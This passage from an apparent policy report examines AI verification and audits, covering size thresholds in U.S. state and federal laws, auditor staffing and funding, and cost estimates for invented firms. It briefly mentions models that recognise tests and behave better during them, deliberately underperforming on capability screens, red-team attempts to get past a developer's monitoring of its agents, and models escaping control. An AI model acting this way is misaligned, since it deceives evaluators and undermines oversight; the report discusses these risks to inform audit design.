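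Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly. The technical layers need much more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined country could probably evade them until that research is done. They also warn that intrusive verification could expose trade secrets or concentrate power, which is one reason they limit verification to large-scale computing.

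### The right model can still be unsafe

All these methods check what ran, but none shows whether running it was a good idea. If an AI medical scribe gets a drug dose wrong, a valid proof shows only that the promised scribe made the error. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for international rules, since a country could comply with every technical limit without reducing the danger the limits were meant to address.

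Proof is more useful when combined with an audit. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, proving which version of a model is running seems feasible with current methods. This proof would tell a customer whether outside evaluators had tested that version. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* says a regulator could require a company to prove, without revealing the models' weights, that it serves only approved models.

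Developers may also be able to prove test results. *zkLLMPoT* describes a system that lets a developer prove how well a model scores on inputs the auditor chooses, while keeping the model hidden. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the supported parts of the calculation took 131 seconds for a 512-token input, so 299 such inputs would take about 11 hours on one GPU. The auditor would still have to choose inputs that reveal something about safety.

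Identity checks would stop a company from showing auditors a safe model and giving customers another. But they wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, whose cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, the proofs will be valid for both its good and its bad behaviour.

For Cleveland Clinic, attestation could confirm automatically that the scribe uses the tested model, the approved instructions and the right filters. A person might check these settings for $500 per customer, so automating the check could save up to $500,000 across 1,000 customers. Somebody would still have to compare the clinic's notes with the ones in the test and find out whether its physicians read the notes they approve.

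## How do laws scale the burden to a developer's size?

Even cheap checks usually happen only if somebody insists on them. Most customers are too small to insist on much, so governments have started to require audits and must decide which developers need one. Legislators usually want to spare small companies. They can measure size by the computing used to train a model, by revenue, by spending on AI or by the number of users. They can also disregard size and base the requirement on what people use the system for.

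### American laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI, and Congress has a similar bill. All of them cover "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and place heavier duties on "large" developers.

California's law came first. AGORA's copy of the text, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

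The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same revenue threshold and also requires no outside audit. An early version required one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal to months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York originally defined large developers by computing, and the state cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

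Illinois kept the $500 million threshold and added an annual audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars any financial interest between auditor and developer, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Only Illinois, of the three states, requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

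The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has two tiers above the basic one. Both depend on a developer's total revenue and total spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

| Law | Threshold, for developers of frontier models | Outside audit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over $500 million revenue in a year | None | In force |
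| New York RAISE Act | Over $500 million revenue in a year | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Annual | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Annual | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months | Bill in committee |

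None of these thresholds depends on the number of customers. A large developer in Illinois needs one audit a year whether it has 100 customers or 100,000, although the audit may take longer at a bigger company. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that each tier of the FRONTIER Act also carries the duties of the tiers below it, so a very large developer would get at least three outside reports a year.

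Those three reports would cover different questions. The annual audit would check whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer could pass by following a weak one. The licensed verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To limit the problem of weak frameworks, the bill has the Commerce Department set minimum requirements. Illinois has no agency that sets such requirements, and its auditors mainly check that companies do what they said they would.

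The bill's future is uncertain. It went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that the other lead sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The original would override state laws on auditing frontier developers, including Illinois's. The new version would override only those that are less strict. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

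President Trump also endorsed outside audits on 29 September 2026, when he and executives from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. Under the accord, developers should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that reads the results. The National Law Review stresses that it is voluntary. The accord sets no penalties, no qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish audit findings, and it does not distinguish between large and small developers.

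### Five companies under the thresholds

The differences between these rules are easiest to see with invented companies. Suppose the first four have each trained a frontier model and have had steady revenue for three years.

| Company | Annual revenue | AI spending in 36 months | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Retail chain with its own model | $20 billion | $600 million | Annual audit | No audit |
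| Laboratory with no product yet | $0 | $12 billion | No audit | No audit |
| Growing AI company | $400 million | $2 billion | No audit | Annual audit |
| Leading AI company | $20 billion | $40 billion | Annual audit | Annual audit and licensed verifier |
| Five people who fine-tune a downloaded frontier model | $1 million | $500,000 | No audit | No audit |

The rules give the same result for the leading AI company but different results for the retail chain and the growing company. Illinois covers the chain because of its large grocery sales, while the FRONTIER Act covers the growing company, which spends more on AI.

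Neither rule would require an audit of the laboratory, which may have the most powerful model of the five. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a developer with no sales stays below them however much it spends. If the laboratory only used its model internally, it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report either, because that duty begins when a developer deploys a model. It would still have to report serious safety incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its work in an emergency. Requiring either revenue or spending, instead of both, would bring in the laboratory but also the retail chain. A threshold based only on spending would bring in the laboratory without the chain.

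It is also unclear how much the exemptions save. The growing company spends about $667 million a year on AI, and a level 1 audit at $300,000 would add less than 0.05% to that. Most companies that can afford to train such a model can also afford to have it audited. The stronger reasons to exempt smaller companies are the time senior staff would spend with auditors and the risk of delaying a release, which may matter more to a company with 50 employees than to one with 5,000.

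The five people who fine-tune a downloaded model couldn't afford $300,000. California's definition of a frontier developer probably excludes them anyway, since it covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Even if they removed the model's refusals, no law in the table would require them to be audited.

### What each measure tracks

An ideal threshold would rise with the harm a developer could do and with the cost of checking it, and it would be hard to manipulate. No available measure does all of this.

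| Measure | Does it track harm? | Does it track the cost of verification? | How could a company game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing | Roughly, for dangerous abilities | Partly: bigger models cost more to test | Train just below the limit, or learn from a stronger model's answers |
| Revenue | Weakly | Weakly, though it tracks ability to pay | Delay sales, or divide the business |
| AI development spending | Better than revenue | Fairly well for the organisation | Classify training costs as something else |
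| Number of users | For common, minor failures | For monitoring and support | Sell through resellers |
| Risk of the use | Well, for foreseeable harms | Well, for each deployment | Describe the use as something safer |

The amount of computing used to train a model is a reasonable sign of what it might be able to do, and a developer knows the figure early. However, a fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a quarter of that in two years and fall well below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the Commerce Department to review the thresholds every two years and consider gains in efficiency. The department could raise them but not lower them, so Congress would have to act if smaller training runs became dangerous.

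Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold based on computing is simple and predictable, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because the developer holds the records. Revenue is easier to verify when a company is publicly traded and publishes audited accounts.

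A government can use revenue to judge which companies can pay. Revenue also rises with the number of customers, at least among companies that sell similar products. But it includes money from unrelated businesses and misses models that a company gives away, which may have more users and less supervision than a model that earns billions.

Development spending is a closer measure of what an organisational audit has to examine. A company that spends more usually has more staff, training runs and internal models, all of which add to *F*, the fixed cost of examining the developer. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts. It doesn't mention the cost of answering customers' requests. The same chips can both train models and serve customers, so a company near the threshold has some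 freedom in how it divides their cost between the two. Because security and evaluation count, a company already close to the threshold could also cross it by spending more on safety.

The number of users matters most for frequent, limited harms. If a model gives bad tax advice once in 10,000 conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day does far more damage than one with 1,000. For a cyberattack, a single user may be enough. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act considers the number of users, among other criteria, when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and it presumes that a model with 10,000 registered business users has a high impact on the EU market. Resellers and downloadable models make these counts unreliable. For example, OpenAI could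 count Ambience as one business user or as 40.

Rules based on use apply to small and large companies alike. The EU AI Act treats a system that ranks job applicants as high-risk even if three people built it. Regulating by use fits the way inspection costs grow with the variety of uses. The weakness, as with risk-based sampling, is that a vendor can misdescribe the use. Use-based rules also do little about risks that arise before deployment, such as theft of the model's weights or the model escaping the developer's control.

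### Splitting a company

The laws in California, New York and Illinois add up the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a developer can't get below the revenue limit by splitting into companies with the same parent. If a developer with $600 million in revenue became three companies with $200 million each under one parent, their combined $600 million would still count.

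The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates, but its definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", while the state laws cover control "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the federal wording might exclude a laboratory that its parent owns directly, which the sponsors are very unlikely to want. A court might read the definition more broadly, but Congress could fix it by copying California's.

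A test based on control also misses close partnerships. A technology company could supply a laboratory with chips, money and customers in return for 40% of its shares, and the laboratory might still count as independent. The EU's definition of a small company is stricter, because it generally adds to a company's own size a proportionate share of any partner that holds between 25% and 50% of it. If a company with 10,000 employees owned 30% of a laboratory with 40 employees, the laboratory would count as having 3,040 and lose its small-company status. Some investors, such as venture capital funds, are exempt, so a start-up can raise money from them without losing its status.

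Two independent companies could also divide the computing for a shared model. If each contributed 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would exceed the limit, but neither company would exceed it alone. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should prevent this.

Developers can also benefit from delays in when their revenue is counted. A developer whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028 would not qualify as large under the state laws until 2029, because they use revenue from the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act would recalculate each month, although a developer would still have 90 days after qualifying to hire an auditor. If a developer releases three models a year, the difference between these methods could be two or three unaudited releases.

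### Lighter or later duties

A law can make compliance easier for small companies, or give them more time, instead of exempting them. The EU AI Act mostly makes compliance easier. Companies with fewer than 250 employees, and with limited turnover or assets, may provide simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems. The maximum fine for most violations is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, but for these companies it is the lower of the two. One with a turnover of €10 million would therefore risk a fine of up to €300,000 instead of €15 million.

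The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules, extends much of this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but employ fewer than 750 people. The Commission also proposed letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for firms with fewer than ten employees. Simplifying that system could save a company more than a discount on the audit would. If it cut the cost by a third from the lowest CEPS estimate of €193,000, the company would save about €64,000, more than twice the €25,000 that Wavect reports as an assessor's fee for a complex product.

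The system must still be accurate, and people must still be able to oversee it. This is the main attraction of the European approach for a product like a medical scribe, because a patient can suffer the same injury whoever made it. But lower fines weaken deterrence. A small company that saved €400,000 by skipping its tests would still gain €100,000 after paying the maximum fine of €300,000, unless the authorities also took its product off the market.

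California's privacy rules stagger the deadlines instead. They require annual cybersecurity audits from businesses that handle a lot of personal data. One trigger combines revenue of more than about $26.6 million with data on at least 250,000 people, or sensitive data on at least 50,000. The first audit reports are due as follows:

| Annual revenue | First report due |
|---|---|
| Over $100 million | April 2028 |
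| $50 million to $100 million | April 2029 |
| Under $50 million | April 2030 |

Under this schedule, large companies are audited first and bear the cost of auditors' early mistakes. By 2030, auditors will probably have standard methods and software, so a small company's first audit may cost less than it would have in 2028. The rules also let a business use an internal auditor who is independent of the work under review, which avoids some outside fees but makes the audit less independent. They also require risk assessments for certain uses of personal data, including some automated decisions, and the deadlines for those assessments don't depend on revenue.

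A staggered schedule suits familiar risks better than new ones. A small company's poor passwords will probably cause about as much harm in 2029 as in 2028, but a small AI developer could train a much more dangerous model in those two years.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley exemption

Financial auditing provides good evidence about size exemptions. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires managers of listed companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies, mainly those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, from the outside opinion. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission extended the exemption to many companies with revenue below $100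 million.

The Commission estimated that the 2020 change would save each newly exempt company about $210,000 a year, with $110,000 of that in audit fees and $100,000 in other costs. That is about 1% of revenue for a company with $20 million in sales and 0.2% for one with $90 million. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Government Accountability Office, 2025) found that large companies pay more in total but that the burden is heavier for small ones relative to their size. Companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost the exemption.

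The early costs were much higher. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above the $75 million limit with similar ones just below it, and found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees. Compliance led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but overall it reduced the market value of small companies. AI audits may also cost much more in the first few years than in later ones.

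Exempting companies has costs too. In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) looked for exempt companies that had probably reported sound controls when their controls were weak. They estimated the effects from 2007 to 2014:

| Effect of the exemption | Estimate |
|---|---:|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Earnings lost because companies didn't fix weak controls | $719 million |
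| Fall in share values that unreported weaknesses delayed | $935 million |

The lost earnings alone were almost twice the savings. The third figure shouldn't be added to the second, because a delayed fall in share prices mostly moves losses from one group of investors to another. The estimates also depend on a statistical model that predicts which companies had hidden weaknesses. Still, they suggest that a company can lose more from an unnoticed problem than it saves on the auditor, even when nobody outside the company gets hurt.

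Some companies changed their behaviour to stay exempt. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies below the limit had invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. An AI developer at $490 million in revenue would have a similar reason to postpone a contract until January. The effect should be smaller if the audit costs only $300,000, since few companies would turn down a $20 million contract to avoid paying it.

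The comparison with Section 404(b) probably understates the danger of exempting AI developers. Investors in a small listed company can lose only what they put in, so the company's size limits most of the damage from bad accounts, but a small AI developer can do far more damage than the company is worth. Companies exempt from Section 404(b) also have an outside auditor for their annual accounts, while an exempt AI developer may have none.

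### What should trigger an audit?

Supporters of size thresholds want new companies to be able to compete. California's legislature said it wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies". Obernolte makes a similar case in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, saying that the FRONTIER Act focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. This argument is strongest for firms that build products on other companies' models, because an audit could take a noticeable share of their revenue, and weaker for developers that have already spent $100 million on training.

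Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* accepts that the bill's tiers protect small laboratories at first, but warns that a company that grows into the top tier may be unable to find a licensed verifier. The threshold could then stop a challenger just as it caught up with the leaders.

Others would regulate the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose triggers such as a company's spending on AI research and development. A company's security and internal use of AI affect all its models, and a rule about the company doesn't need rewriting whenever training methods change. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, though a developer must first have trained a model above the computing limit. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the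 bill because it licenses verifiers to judge each very large developer's framework and leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute. However, a rule about big companies can miss a dangerous model from a small company.

A regulator could also decide which models to review based on what they can do. The Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, and thinks audits by private firms aren't enough. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would track catastrophic harm better than revenue does, but someone would have to test each model first to learn whether it needed a full review. A cheap screen could settle this for most models, but it would have to include attempts to draw out hidden abilities. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the full review by submitting a model that underperformed.

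Supporters of regulating use point out that most people encounter AI through a particular product, such as a medical scribe or a hiring tool. A catastrophic-risk audit of OpenAI does little for an applicant whom an employer's software wrongly rejects. The employer or its vendor has to check that software, and a small employer can reject people just as unfairly as a large one. But regulating use can't replace an audit of the developer, because a hospital can't check how securely the model's weights are stored.

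Any size exemption may leave the riskiest small developers unregulated. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Auditing every small company would be a very expensive way to address this, since most of them will never build anything dangerous.

These positions conflict less if the law uses each trigger for a different purpose. It could use computing, and later test results, to determine which developers need an audit. It could base the depth of the organisation's audit on development spending, and select deployments for inspection by the risk of the use. Revenue would then affect deadlines, paperwork and fees, but a developer with a dangerous model would need an audit even if it had never sold anything.

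This would cover the laboratory with no product, but not the five people who removed a downloaded model's refusals. Rules on use would apply to them if they sold the modified model as a medical scribe, but they would be unlikely to register for an audit if they used it to plan cyberattacks.

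## Could a tiered regime be staffed and paid for?

Any of these triggers would create more work for auditors, and few people can do that work yet. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI. The largest group they list is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, had 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, had 15 to 20.

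### Money has arrived faster than people

CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

METR has found it harder to hire people than to raise money. Its chief executive said the problem was talent, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, even though METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Brundage's institute AVERI wanted $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate,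 $71 million would pay for about 76 people for two years, compared with the fewer than 50 METR had in October.

Thorough reviews take a lot of staff time. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR also spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Updates* lists eight reviews or tests of a developer's models or safeguards between January and early November 2026, six involving Anthropic and two involving OpenAI.

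Only two of the eight are evaluations of a model before its release. The US Commerce Department once expected its reporting rule for advanced models to cover at most 15 companies. If each released three models a year, there would be 45 releases to evaluate. Other groups test models too, but most are smaller than METR.

Permanent oversight would use up the supply even faster. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. At six people per developer, METR's entire staff could cover about eight developers, with no one left to visit sites such as hospitals.

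Evaluators also have less time with each model. Some testers told Axios that they now get days before a release instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several teams may have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on requests. New tests can be expensive to build too. The evaluation company EquiStamp would need unpublished software flaws for a harder cybersecurity test, and one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the test, so evaluators would benefit from sharing it.

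The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation of the most powerful models, but Brundage and colleagues note that this depends on whether developers can find qualified evaluators. They think auditors could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower assurance levels, though not yet at the highest. To increase the supply of auditors, they propose training academic researchers, accrediting auditors, and combining large audit firms with small specialist groups. They also want limited legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice. Without it, an auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, because a lawsuit from a developer could cost far more than the fee.

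### Who should pay the auditor?

The simplest arrangement is for developers to pay, as listed companies pay their accountants. This needs no new institution, but it gives auditors a reason to please their clients. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

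The pressure is greatest on small auditors. If a 30-person company earned half its income from one developer, a critical report could put 15 jobs at risk. A large firm could more easily afford to lose the client. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluators who work inside Anthropic, but said in a blog post quoted by CNBC that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also wants evaluators to own none of its shares and not to depend on it financially. Accenture can be financially independent of Anthropic only if Anthropic's fees are a small part of its income.

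An evaluator funded by donations instead of fees can still depend on developers in other ways. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from developers and needs their permission to study unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". A legal right of access would help, because a developer could no longer shut out an evaluator that had criticised it.

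Evaluators also need to be free to publish. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain limited kinds of information, such as customer data. METR is allowed to say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. But Rodriguez reports that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on that figure, however independent its funding is.

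A levy would keep an auditor's income from depending on any one developer. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or an estimated $10 million to $50 million, into a fund. The fund would choose and pay the auditors, and would rotate them so that none worked with the same developer for too long. Five companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million in total, enough to employ roughly 110 to 540 people for a year at AVERI's cost per person. That could double the present workforce if enough people could be found to hire. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an industry body start the fund. A compulsory levy would be safer, since a company that disliked the auditors could otherwise stop contributing.

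Insurers have reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. They could require an audit before selling a policy, or charge less to developers that pass one. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy's limit. With a $100 million limit, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million one. Insurers may therefore support good checks on common failures but spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks are more systemic than those covered by car insurance, and also want stronger liability laws.

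Governments can pay auditors out of taxes and give them legal powers to demand evidence. Public auditors don't have to win clients, but they depend on a legislature for continued funding, and a government that wants its AI companies to grow may not want them to report problems. To hire auditors, governments would also have to compete with job offers of $503,000. A compulsory levy, with a public body choosing the auditors, would avoid the worst conflict of interest without relying on general taxation, though this arrangement would still need protection from political interference.

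### Would competing auditors cut corners?

Several recent proposals rely on private auditors that the government licenses. In September, California's governor signed one of them, SB 813, which creates a framework for outside assessments of AI risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The non-profit Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act and describes its aim as a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

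Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that because nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI, governments should authorise several competing private bodies and let them try different standards, methods and prices. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that did would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

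Critics expect competition among verifiers to favour speed and low prices. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency thought a package too risky for the top rating, the bank could go to another, so strict agencies lost business. The agencies had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to put an agency out of business.

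Customers won't necessarily correct this. Someone buying a building wants it to have passed a strict fire inspection because they could lose it in a fire. A company buying AI may prefer a lenient verifier, because the product will have fewer restrictions and much of the harm may fall on other people.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, agrees that verifiers without government oversight could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. He proposes that the government license them, so that a careless verifier could lose its whole business. Ball's plan also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The FRONTIER Act would add rules on conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office would monitor whether there are enough auditors, according to PolicyRisk.

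The threat of losing a licence works better the sooner mistakes are discovered. A verifier that approves an inaccurate medical-coding tool may be found out within months, when insurers reject the bills, but one that overlooks a model's ability to help with a rare kind of attack might keep its licence for years. Scholl's objection is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of the FRONTIER Act.

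The government could find mistakes sooner by repeating some audits. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States, and mention repeat audits as one way to inspect quality. If the government repeated one audit in 20 at random, a firm that did 40 audits a year would have an 87% chance of having at least one repeated.

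Scholl also considers assigning auditors to developers at random, but objects that this would remove auditors' incentive to compete. That would be true if every auditor got an equal share of the work. But the government could give more assignments to auditors whose findings held up when someone else repeated the audit. Auditors would then compete on accuracy, and developers would have no say in who examined them.

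An independent and careful auditor can still be wrong because the tests are limited. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that evaluators can learn much from results about settings they haven't tested. Better funding would let auditors test more settings, but someone would still have to identify the right ones to test.

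### A budget for three firms

The table estimates a year's verification for three invented firms. Firm A is a start-up, Firm B is an established software company and Firm C is a leading developer. Each customer has one deployment.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Annual revenue | $2 million | $200 million | $20 billion |
| Customers | 20 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| Model releases | 1 | 2 | 4 |
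| Variants | 0 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Customers inspected | 20 | 290 | 299 |
| Audit of the organisation | $10,000 | $450,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Release evaluations | $36,000 | $72,000 | $144,000 |
| Checks on variants | $0 | $15,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Inspections | $100,000 | $1,450,000 | $1,495,000 |
| **Total** | **$146,000** | **$1,987,000** | **$4,139,000** |
| Share of revenue | 7.3% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
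| Cost per customer | $7,300 | $397 | $4 |

The assumptions are as follows:

- An inspection costs $5,000. This is a guess, and would pay for about a week of one inspector's time.
- A release evaluation costs $36,000, the earlier estimate for running a set of agent tests eight times. It covers only computing.
- Every variant gets a $10 screen, and 1% go on to a $2,000 targeted test.
- Firm A's audit costs about as much as a cheap outside assessment of a narrow product. Firm B pays the middle of the range for a level 1 audit, and Firm C pays the minimum for level 2.
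- Firms B and C inspect enough customers for a 95% chance of finding a violation if 1% of deployments are in violation.

Firm C has 200 times as many customers as Firm B but pays only about twice as much, because it needs nine more inspections. Most of the extra cost comes from its variants and its deeper audit. If Firm C inspected every customer, the inspections alone would cost $5 billion, or a quarter of its revenue.

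Sampling hardly helps Firm A. If one of its 20 customers is a violator, an auditor has to inspect 19 customers for a 95% chance of finding the violator. The firm also has few customers to share the cost of its release evaluation, which alone takes 1.8% of its revenue.

### What lighter duties would save

A complete exemption would save Firm A $146,000 and leave its 20 customers with no outside check. This might be acceptable if they all used the product to draft emails, but if they were hospitals, patients would bear the risk.

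Inspecting five of the 20 customers, the number the square-root rule gives, would cut the total to $71,000, or 3.6% of revenue. But if two of the 20 were breaking the rules, a random sample of five would have a 55% chance of missing both.

Inspecting according to risk would be better. If four customers use the product for medical notes and 16 use it for email, the auditor could visit all four medical customers and three of the email customers. The total cost would be $81,000, and only 13 low-risk customers would go without a visit.

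Firm A could save more if it builds on another company's model and that company shares a recent evaluation. A $2,000 test of Firm A's own changes might then replace the $36,000 evaluation. With the seven inspections, the total would fall to $47,000, or 2.4% of revenue. The targeted test could miss a new danger outside medical notes and email, so Firm A shouldn't get this discount if it has weakened the original model's safeguards.

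Larger firms could also pay part of the bill. A levy of 0.05% of Firm C's revenue would raise $10 million, enough to pay for the full set of checks at 68 firms like Firm A. This would spare small firms the cost without exempting them from the checks.

### How far the totals could move

The next table changes the assumptions. Each row starts again from the original budget, and the percentages are shares of revenue.

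| Change | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $146,000 (7.3%) | $2.0 million (1.0%) | $4.1 million (0.02%) |
| Inspections cost $1,000 | $66,000 (3.3%) | $0.8 million (0.4%) | $2.9 million (0.01%) |
| Inspections cost $20,000 | $446,000 (22%) | $6.3 million (3.2%) | $8.6 million (0.04%) |
| Ten distinct groups of customers | $146,000 (7.3%) | $11.8 million (5.9%) | $17.6 million (0.09%) |
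| Screen flags 20% of variants | $146,000 (7.3%) | $2.2 million (1.1%) | $23.1 million (0.12%) |
| As above, and a tenth of flagged variants need a $300,000 audit | $146,000 (7.3%) | $5.2 million (2.6%) | $323 million (1.6%) |

The price of an inspection matters most to Firm A. At $20,000 each, inspections would take a fifth of its revenue. A video call and a review of settings might cost $1,000, but would be a poor way to find out whether physicians read the notes they approve.

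Variety among customers is the biggest problem for Firm B. If its 5,000 customers fall into ten equal groups, such as hospitals, banks and employers, and each group needs its own sample, the auditor has to inspect 225 of the 500 customers in each group, or 2,250 customers in total (45%). If only one group is high-risk and the auditor aims to detect a 5% violation rate in the other nine, 729 inspections are enough, and the total cost falls to $4.2 million, or 2.1% of revenue.

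Firm C's total depends mainly on its variants. If the screen flags 20% of them, 10,000 variants need targeted tests. Fully auditing a tenth of those would cost $300 million. The firm could pay for these 1,000 audits, but it couldn't find enough auditors to complete them in a year. It would have to improve the screen, stop customers from making certain changes, or accept a narrower examination of the flagged variants.

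### The cost of monitoring

These budgets leave out the cost of monitoring, which grows with use. If each customer has 100 conversations a day, Firm C handles 100 million a day. By the earlier estimates, reviewing every flagged case at that volume would cost $215 million a year, more than 50 times the rest of Firm C's budget but only 1.1% of its revenue. An extra filter would cut that to $4.3 million, which would still double the budget.

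Firm B would handle 500,000 conversations a day. Its reviewers would cost about $1.1 million a year without the extra filter and about $22,000 with it. Firm A would handle 2,000 conversations a day and get two false alarms, which one employee could read in a few minutes. But it would struggle to cover the fixed cost of building the filters, so it would probably have to use a larger developer's.

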